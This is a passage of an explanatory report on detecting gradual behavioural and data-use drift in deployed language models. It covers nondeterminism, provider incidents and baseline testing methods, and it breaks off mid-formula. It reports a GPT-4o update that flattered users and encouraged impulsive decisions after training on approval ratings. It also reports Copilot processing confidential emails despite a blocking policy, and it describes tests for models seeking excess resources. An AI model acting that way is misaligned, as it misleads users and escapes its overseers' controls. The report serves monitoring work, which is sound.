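# Detecting gradual behavioural drift in deployed language models and monitoring the data they access

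## What can change in a deployed language model system

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Organisations use these models in customer services, search tools and office software, usually by sending requests over the internet to a company that hosts the model. The provider is the company that supplies the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. An endpoint is the network address at which a provider serves a named model.

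A deployed language model system may start to give vaguer answers, rely on an outdated document, or read files it never read before. Monitoring compares later measurements with a baseline, which is a record of how the system behaved and which data it read at an earlier time. This is difficult because requests still succeed, so they trigger no alarm, and because a language model often gives different answers to the same question even when nothing about it has changed.

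### The path of one request

An employee asks her company's internal policy assistant, "How many days of parental leave can I take?" The harness, the company's software around the model, receives the question first. It checks who she is and which documents she may access, and looks up what the assistant has stored from her earlier conversations (its memory). Then it searches the document index. When the company loaded its handbooks, a second, smaller model converted each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the search picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The harness combines these passages with the question and the system prompt, a standing instruction such as "answer only from the passages supplied". It sends all of this to the model's endpoint, with settings such as how much intermediate reasoning the model may write before it answers.

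At the provider, a router passes the request to one of many servers. The server runs the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, at a certain numerical precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each number. Before answering, the model may call a tool, for example to look up the user's remaining leave in the payroll system. The harness runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model for a second round.

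Any part of this path can change without the others.

| Part | Who controls it | Does the deployer hear of a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Usually, if the deployer has fixed a version; with a moving name, perhaps only through a changelog |
| Numerical precision | Provider | Seldom |
| Serving software and hardware | Provider, or a cloud company that resells the model | Seldom; some interfaces return a code that changes with the backend |
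| Reasoning settings | Deployer, where the interface allows it; the provider sets the default | Knows its own setting; may miss a new default |
| System prompt | Deployer | Yes, though the person who edits it may not tell the person who monitors |
| Document index | Owners of the documents; the embedding model may come from a provider | Rarely for single edits |
| Tools | Deployer's other departments, or outside suppliers | Only if the tool's owner announces it |
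| Permissions | Deployer's IT administrators | The identity system records it; the assistant's team may never look there |
| Memory | Nobody directly; it builds up from use | No |
| Users' inputs | Users | No |

The lower rows describe how companies commonly divide the work, but a company can divide it differently. A company that runs an openly released model on its own machines also takes over the provider's work in the first three rows.

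### What providers announce

Whether the weights can change depends largely on the model name that the deployer puts in the request. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. Some older short names are pointers that move to the newest dated version. Google also offers aliases that always point to its latest stable Gemini model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August and 7 October 2026. Both times, OpenAI recommended other models for production use. A company that had built its assistant on that name would have had to read the changelog to learn that the model had changed.

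Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets customers choose how a standard deployment changes model version. The deployment can switch when a new default version appears, switch when its current version retires, or never switch automatically. Microsoft gives customers at least two weeks' notice of a new default. A deployment that is never upgraded returns errors once its model retires.

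Providers give much less notice when they change the system that serves the weights than when they change the weights themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same, and says such an update is the most likely explanation when a stable model starts to behave differently. Microsoft documents a field named system_fingerprint, a string that identifies the backend configuration. A deployer who stores it with every response can see that the configuration has changed, but not which part. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible changes, including new GPU software and quantisation, which means storing the weights in fewer bits to save money. Chauvin and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that some providers might do this without announcing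 it.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that release notes describe general improvements and leave out what a particular application depends on, such as strict formatting. It also cites three bugs that degraded one of Anthropic's models in 2025 while the interface stayed the same.

For example, in a post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a team asked whether Google had replaced a Gemini model without changing its name. The team uses the model to score 33 one-second audio clips per request. The results had become less consistent, although the team had not changed its settings since April. It could not tell from its own side whether Google had replaced the model, and the post does not show that Google had.

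### Kinds of drift

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed system responds to comparable inputs. Chishti and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that can violate what an application expects. The wider sense works better for detection, because whoever monitors the system sees a change before learning whether anyone intended it.

Data-use drift is a change over time in which data a system reads, how much it reads, for whom or for what purpose. Suppose an administrator widens a group's permissions, and the system starts to read salary files when staff ask about job grades. Every answer may still be correct, in which case testing the answers would reveal nothing wrong.

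Input drift is a change in what users send. If half the staff suddenly ask about a merger that no handbook covers, the assistant will reply "I could not find this" far more often, even though nobody has changed it. Anyone who looks only at the outputs could easily mistake this for behavioural drift.

Drift that looks gradual on a chart sometimes is gradual, as when new policies pile up in the index beside the old ones they replace, or when memory accumulates. The weights of a hosted model, however, stay the same until someone replaces them, so the model itself changes in steps. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one unchanging task, predicting an electronic property of materials. A single undocumented update in November 2024 shifted the typical error by nearly half a unit within a day.

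A series of small changes can look like gradual drift. If a system undergoes twelve changes in a year, such as prompt edits and server updates, and each lowers the share of correct answers by half a percentage point, no single drop stands out from the weekly variation, and the yearly chart shows a smooth decline of six points. Even a single change has a gradual effect when it is first released to a small share of traffic, which is common practice. An investigator trying to repair a sudden change can look up its date in a list of releases, but to trace a slow accumulation she has to examine the contents of the index or the memory.

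Ordinary service monitoring misses both. The error rate counts requests that fail, for example because a server is down or a message is malformed. If the model gives last year's leave allowance, the server logs a success because the response is complete and valid. Response time depends mostly on the length of the prompt and the answer and on how busy the servers are, and a wrong number takes no longer to write than a right one. A change in the system shows up in these measures only when it affects length or format, for instance when the model starts to reason for longer.

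### Why identical requests get different answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the server converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

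where the sum runs over all tokens j. Say the answer about parental leave has reached the number, and only two tokens are in play: "ten" with a logit of 2 and "twelve" with a logit of 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. The log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability at T = 1, here −0.31 for "ten". The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At temperature 1, then, about one employee in four would read "twelve", with no change anywhere in the system.

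At temperature 0 the server skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. In theory this makes every answer repeatable. In practice it does not, as *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found with an older model, GPT-4o mini: about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs, and at 0.7 almost every run did. (The "drift" of that title is scatter between repeated runs, which needs no change over time.)

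Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such small differences can change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied in probability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that token, the model was continuing two different texts. Across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together), the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the accuracy by more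 than 3 points. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition varies on a single machine. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, Horace He argues that a server given exactly the same batch returns exactly the same result, but that batch size varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment. He sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical throughout,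 though generation was slower.

A later experiment supports He's account, using a task similar to the company assistant's. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked models to judge from regulatory documents whether a device met a requirement, and to quote the evidence. When eight clients sent requests to his own server at once, output varied on 58 of 70 prompts with ordinary routines and on none with batch-independent routines.

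He also sent the 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, five times on each of two days in October 2026. Responses from all 14 varied, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. The number of prompts with a changed verdict in a single day ranged from 0 to 18 across deployments. The usual advice to set the temperature to 0 often did not help, because eight deployments rejected the setting and Google's four accept it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. Turning reasoning down made verdicts less stable in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. The cited passages also changed more than the verdicts did. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own interface, changed its verdict on 11 prompts and its cited passages on 23, so a monitor that checks only the final answer would miss many of these changes.

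Two of Suzuki's results show that the way a model is served can by itself affect its output. With the same version and settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 varied its output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on 2 through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave steady verdicts within each day, but one or two differed between days, although the model's name stayed the same. Its wording also varied far more between the days than within either, which suggests a small change on Google's side more than chance. The components that process and search documents can vary too. In his tests, text recognition, embedding and approximate search each gave varying results until he fixed how their servers ran.

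Averaging over many questions reduces noise but does not eliminate it. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of one assistant with long-term memory, all at temperature 0, answered between 1,199 and 1,212 of 1,540 questions correctly. A drop of ten questions from one week to the next would therefore be weak evidence of drift, and a single observation is weaker still. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and took this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, and noise could have produced the same result. Distinguishing noise from a real change requires repeated runs and a statistical test.

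### What practitioners find hard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected the difficulties that people meet in this work. For NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. They put total attendance at over 250, although their figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. They sort monitoring into six categories:

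- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operational (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?)
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale impacts on society

Which data a system reads has no category of its own but falls under the operational, security and compliance categories. The paper mentions data use among the things that monitors cannot observe directly.

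The barriers listed under functionality, meaning known obstacles, include detecting degradation and drift. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another barrier is the lack of ground truth, meaning a set of answers known to be right. The company assistant has no ground truth from its first day because nobody marks its thousands of replies as right or wrong, and an employee who gets the wrong leave allowance may not notice for months. Baselines are listed as a gap, meaning a matter that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established them, and wanted agreed thresholds beyond which a deviation triggers a review.

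Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what participants said and excerpts from the literature, which two reviewers sorted by theme. They did not test any monitoring methods, so their list shows where practitioners struggle but not which remedies work. The operational barrier they name, fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure, appears in the example. The identity system records who asked about parental leave, the index records which passages it returned, the payroll system records the lookup, and the provider has whatever it kept of the model call. Unless the harness adds a common request number to all four records, nobody can later reconstruct how the answer was produced.

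## Documented cases of unnoticed change

Providers wrote the fullest public accounts of unnoticed change after their customers had complained. Their engineers can see the weights, the servers and the release history, but they missed these changes before release and took weeks to explain some of them.

### Anthropic, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three separate faults in the serving system, which runs the models on three kinds of chip and serves users both directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

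One fault was in the router. From 5 August it sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests over its servers, and the share began to rise. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On the cloud services, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

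A deployer would have had little chance of catching this in mid-August. If she had sent 100 test questions and the router had treated each one independently, the probability that none reached a wrong server would have been 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 45%. The routing was actually "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a few users got poor service repeatedly and most were unaffected. Anthropic did not say how much worse a misrouted answer was. If it was ten percentage points less likely to be right, overall accuracy fell by 0.08 points in mid-August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. For comparison, the score of the assistant tested in *MemCode* varied by 0.8 points between identical runs.

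Another fault produced symptoms that were easy to recognise. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected requests to Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and requests to Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

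Anthropic had found the remaining fault in December 2024 and put in a workaround. To choose the next token, the server must find the most probable ones by comparing probabilities stored across many chips, because the model is too large for one. The model calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token was left out of the choice. In the earlier example of the leave allowance, "ten" had a probability of 73%, and leaving it out would mean that every employee read "twelve".

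On 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new code to deal with the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second defect, in a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The defect could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before the method, or whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints that fitted the same defect. It never reproduced the defect on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and warned that the tokens near the cut-off might differ slightly from before. A deployer with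 an older baseline could therefore detect a small change caused by the repair.

Anthropic normally checks a release with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks, and tries it on a small "canary" group first. None of this caught the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a task. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change. In response, Anthropic announced evaluations that separate working from broken implementations more reliably, continuous evaluations on the production servers, and better tools for following up complaints without weakening privacy.

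### Anthropic, March to April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the next round of complaints to three changes in the harness, which affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API was unaffected, so a test that called the model directly would not have detected the problem. The continuous evaluations promised in 2025 could have missed the changes for this reason.

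On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. Anthropic announced the change in an in-product dialog, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

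On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to save money when users returned to old sessions. The server keeps a processed copy of a recent conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. That copy has usually gone after an hour's inactivity, so Anthropic decided to delete the model's older reasoning once at that point and send a shorter conversation. A bug made the program delete older reasoning on every later turn as well. The model's earlier edits remained in the conversation, but its reasons for making them did not. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

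This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and staff use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle at some point. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, and Anthropic released the fix on 10 April. When its engineers later gave two models the faulty code and the related repositories to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

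The last change was an instruction added to the system prompt when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the model tends to be wordy, the instruction limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed one line of the prompt at a time to measure its effect (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not name the evaluation or give the number of runs. Among many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely.

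Laid out by date, the changes show why users experienced one vague decline:

- 4 to 26 March: lower default effort only
- 26 March to 7 April: lower effort and the deleted reasoning
- 7 to 10 April: deleted reasoning only
- 10 to 16 April: none of the three, for anyone running the corrected version
- 16 to 20 April: the limit on length

Each change also affected different people. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while someone who left sessions open overnight would have had trouble from late March. The two would have reported different problems with different start dates. Average satisfaction would have fallen, partly recovered and fallen again, with no single date to match against a release. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation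 in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

Anthropic announced these remedies:

- More of its staff will use the same build of Claude Code as the public.
- It will improve its internal code review tool and give it access to more of the related code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, with continued ablations.
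- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.
- A dedicated account on the social network X will explain product decisions.

### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

Sycophancy in language models is a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains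 what went wrong*. OpenAI has not said how many of them encountered the behaviour.

The cause lay in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

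OpenAI's evaluations before release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like the update. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, among other measures. The company had also trained the model partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

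Users complained quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of uncritical praise for almost any idea, including support for delusions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Detection was much faster than in Anthropic's cases, probably because the whole user base received the same change within two days and the symptom was easy to describe. Users experienced three changes in behaviour in less than a week, counting the prompt edit and the return to the old model.

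OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers test some releases before launch.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

In July 2026 a report circulated that OpenAI had cut the reasoning budget (the limit on intermediate reasoning) of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence for this is weak. There is better evidence for two other changes to the product in the same few days, and users could have mistaken either for a smaller reasoning budget.

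OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, introduces Sol as the company's flagship. On 12 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and use up less of each customer's allowance (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). He said that OpenAI would quantify the exact effect and share it. The announcement did not specify a method. Shorter reasoning would save computing, but so would more efficient serving or better caching, neither of which would change the answers.

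The next day OpenAI reduced how much text Sol could take in when used through Codex, its programming assistant. The software developer Vaughan (2026) reported in *The Context Window Gap* that the usable context window fell from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens, a 26.9% cut made without advance notice. When a session outgrows the window, Codex replaces the earlier part with a summary, which loses detailed reasoning and tool output. This happens sooner with a smaller window, and a user might well conclude that the model had begun to think less carefully.

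Vaughan thinks the limit is sensible engineering, because a summary of a shorter history is more reliable than one of a million-token session. He notes that the figure had moved between roughly the same two values with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and infers that OpenAI is still adjusting it. A later version of Codex updated the software's information about the window to match the new limit, so users could look up that change. They would have needed counts of reasoning tokens for similar requests before and after to test the claim about reasoning.

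### Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential emails, early 2026

The best-documented change in data handling involves Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Microsoft (2025) announced this control for emails in June 2025, with a preview that month and general release planned for August. The preview did not include alerts or audit records.

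On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential despite a policy meant to prevent this. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected. The website's author learned from a reader's comment that the error had affected his own organisation. By the time he tested the policy with a confidential message, the fix had been applied and Copilot refused to disclose the contents. He notes that checking the Sent Items folder would have been an easy test before release, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

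Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Users had written the emails themselves. That limits the harm, but a permissions check would have found nothing wrong, because each user was entitled to read the messages and only Copilot was not supposed to process them.

Microsoft began releasing a fix in stages on 10 February, 20 days after the first reports. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026) suggests that press coverage sped up the fix. Coverage may have sped up the later stages, but the release began three days before Office365ITPros, which Neowin credits with spotting the advisory, published its article. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported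 that the fix was still incomplete in mid-February and that Microsoft had not said how many organisations were affected. Britain's National Health Service had flagged the problem internally. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* notes that Microsoft classed the incident as an "advisory", a label it usually uses when scope or impact is limited. Microsoft later said that it had deployed a fix worldwide.

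Office365ITPros could not tell whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. If it dates from the first preview, it lasted about eight months before the repair began. In that case Copilot's use of data never drifted, because the control had never worked for those two folders, and comparing reads from month to month would have shown no difference. A test message with a confidential label would have exposed the fault at any point while it existed.

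### Why these cases give no rate

All these cases became public because people noticed a change and wrote about it, so they cannot show how often such changes occur. Nearly all involve products with very many users, where even a fault in 0.8% of requests produces complaints. An internal assistant with 300 users might have the same fault for a year without users discussing it with each other. Changes that were brief, slow or pleasant to users are also less likely to be reported.

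Users or customers reported the problem in most of these cases. Providers have little reason to publish an account of a fault that their tests stopped before release, so these cases do not show that users detect changes better than tests do. Most of the published explanations come from the companies responsible, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

Many incidents are documented in much less detail. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened a notice headed *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Eight minutes later it listed three affected interfaces but no cause, and did not make clear whether the answers had got worse or the service had slowed down. To estimate how often such incidents occur, researchers would have to choose a sample of endpoints in advance and test them all at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had complained.

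The table counts time to repair from the start of the change, unless it states otherwise.

| Change | Began | Extent | Who noticed | Why checks missed it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Users | Noisy evaluations; few requests affected at first | 30 days to the first fix; 42 days to reach Vertex AI, longer on Bedrock |
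| Anthropic: stray characters | 25 Aug 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Users reported worse answers generally | No test for unexpected characters | 8 days |
| Anthropic: lost top tokens | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4; share not published | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | Fault came and went with batch size and debugging tools | 9–10 days for Haiku 3.5, 17–18 for Opus 3 |
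| Anthropic: lower default effort | 4 Mar 2026 | Claude Code users on the default; number not published | Users | Tests showed the loss, but Anthropic judged it acceptable | 34 days |
| Anthropic: deleted reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour; number not published | Users | Rare condition; other experiments hid it | 15 days |
| Anthropic: limit on length | 16 Apr 2026 | Three models in Claude Code; 3% drop on one evaluation | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | First set of evaluations too narrow | 4 days |
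| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 Apr 2025 | ChatGPT's GPT-4o users; number not published | Users, some testers beforehand | No sycophancy test; favourable A/B results outweighed testers' doubts | About 5 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: smaller window in Codex, per Vaughan | 13 Jul 2026 | Window cut by 26.9%; number of users not published | Users | Not applicable: OpenAI set the limit itself | Still in place on 20 July |
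| GPT-5.6 Sol: smaller reasoning budget | July 2026, if at all | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft: Copilot read confidential emails, per Office365ITPros | Unknown; first reports 21 Jan 2026 | Sent Items and Drafts; number of organisations not published | Customers | Not explained; users had permission to read the emails | Fix began 20 days after the first reports |

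## Repeated tests of behaviour against a fixed baseline

A deployer can check for drift without waiting for complaints by asking the system the same questions at regular intervals and comparing its answers with those it gave at the start. The result depends heavily on the choice and number of questions, and on who or what grades the answers.

### An early test and its flaw

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 821 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only its answer.

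Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Even when a model wrote out its reasoning, it usually listed the possible divisors and then asserted that none worked, without testing them. GPT-4's default answer had changed, but it had not lost an ability to recognise primes, because neither version had shown one.

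A test with equal numbers of primes and composites would have avoided this mistake but could have hidden the change in behaviour. A model scores 50% on such a test whether it always answers "prime" or always answers "composite", so accuracy would have stayed near 50% while almost every answer changed. That change would matter to a company whose software acts on the answers. A good test therefore contains items with different correct answers, and its results include how often the system gave each answer as well as how often it was right.

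The code test in the same study raised a similar problem. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy programming problems to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March and 10% in June. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the judge could not run. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. Format and correctness need separate scores, because a programmer reading the answer would hardly notice the marks, but a program that runs the answer automatically would fail.

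### Choosing behaviours and writing items

The company assistant from the parental-leave example could have a test like this:

| Behaviour | Example item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "How many days of parental leave can I take?" | A program compares the number with the handbook |
| Refusals | A harmless question about reporting a manager; a request for help in forging a sick note | Share refused, separately for harmless and improper requests |
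| Format | A request for a leave summary with three fixed fields | A program checks that all three fields are there |
| Tone | A message from an employee whose expense claim has failed twice | A person or a model grader applies a written scale |
| Disclosure of personal data | A question from an ordinary account about the salary of an invented employee, whose record the tester has placed in a restricted file | A program searches the answer for the invented figure |

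Real requests, with personal details removed, are the best source of test items because they contain the abbreviations, typing errors and missing context found in actual use. Each item needs a written marking rule before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, markers may become stricter or more lenient once they suspect that the system's behaviour has changed.

A single score over all behaviours can hide a change in one of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on harmful medical advice to see how well a test could detect the effect. In a trial run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two kinds had clearly shifted. One was self-interest, the tendency to accept more resources or access than a task needs.

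### Recording the configuration

Two test runs are comparable only if the tester knows what was the same in both. For each run she should store every answer in full, along with:

- the model ID, provider, region and any backend code such as system_fingerprint
- the temperature, reasoning setting and token limit
- the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools
- the version of the document index
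- the test account's permissions and the contents of its memory
- the rules for repeating a request that fails or gets no answer
- the grader's model ID, prompt and settings

Testers should reset the memory before each run, since the assistant may otherwise store the test questions and answer differently the next time. They should also send the questions through the complete harness, because a fault in the harness can leave direct requests to the model unaffected, as the Claude Code incidents of 2026 showed.

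Whether a test detects a behavioural change can depend on the model's reasoning setting. Kaplan trained several copies of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on sets of 6,000 medical answers with different shares of harmful ones. With reasoning on, the copy trained on three-quarters harmful answers chose the self-interested option about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, their rates differed by 30 percentage points. If a deployer tests with reasoning on and later turns it down to save money, the test results therefore don't cover the system that users get. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

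How the tester handles missing answers also affects the result. When the model used up its token limit without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. A later experiment instead cut off the reasoning and forced an answer, which revealed a small drift that the earlier procedure had hidden. The tester should therefore report the number of unanswered items and repeated attempts with the score.

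### Measuring ordinary variation

Before looking for a change, the tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan measured this with a null test, in which each model answered all the questions twice under the same conditions. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of true differences compatible with the data) excluded zero. This should happen by chance in about 5% of comparisons, so the test worked as intended.

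Kaplan also found that the model grader that classified the answers accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, and the tested models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better grader. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The null test did not measure this variation because it ran on one server.

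A null test shows that a method rarely reports a change that did not happen. To show that the method also detects real changes, Kaplan used the copies trained on known shares of harmful advice. A deployer can more simply remove a paragraph from the system prompt, lower the reasoning setting or delete a handbook from a copy of the index, and check whether the score falls.

### How many items

The number of items depends on the size of the change that matters. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of items correctly, and the company wants to know if this falls to 87%. It accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that the test reports a change in 5% of cases when there is none. The test is two-sided, so a rise counts as a change too. The company wants 80% power, which means that the test should detect the real fall in 80% of cases. If each period uses its own independent items, the number needed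 in each period is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

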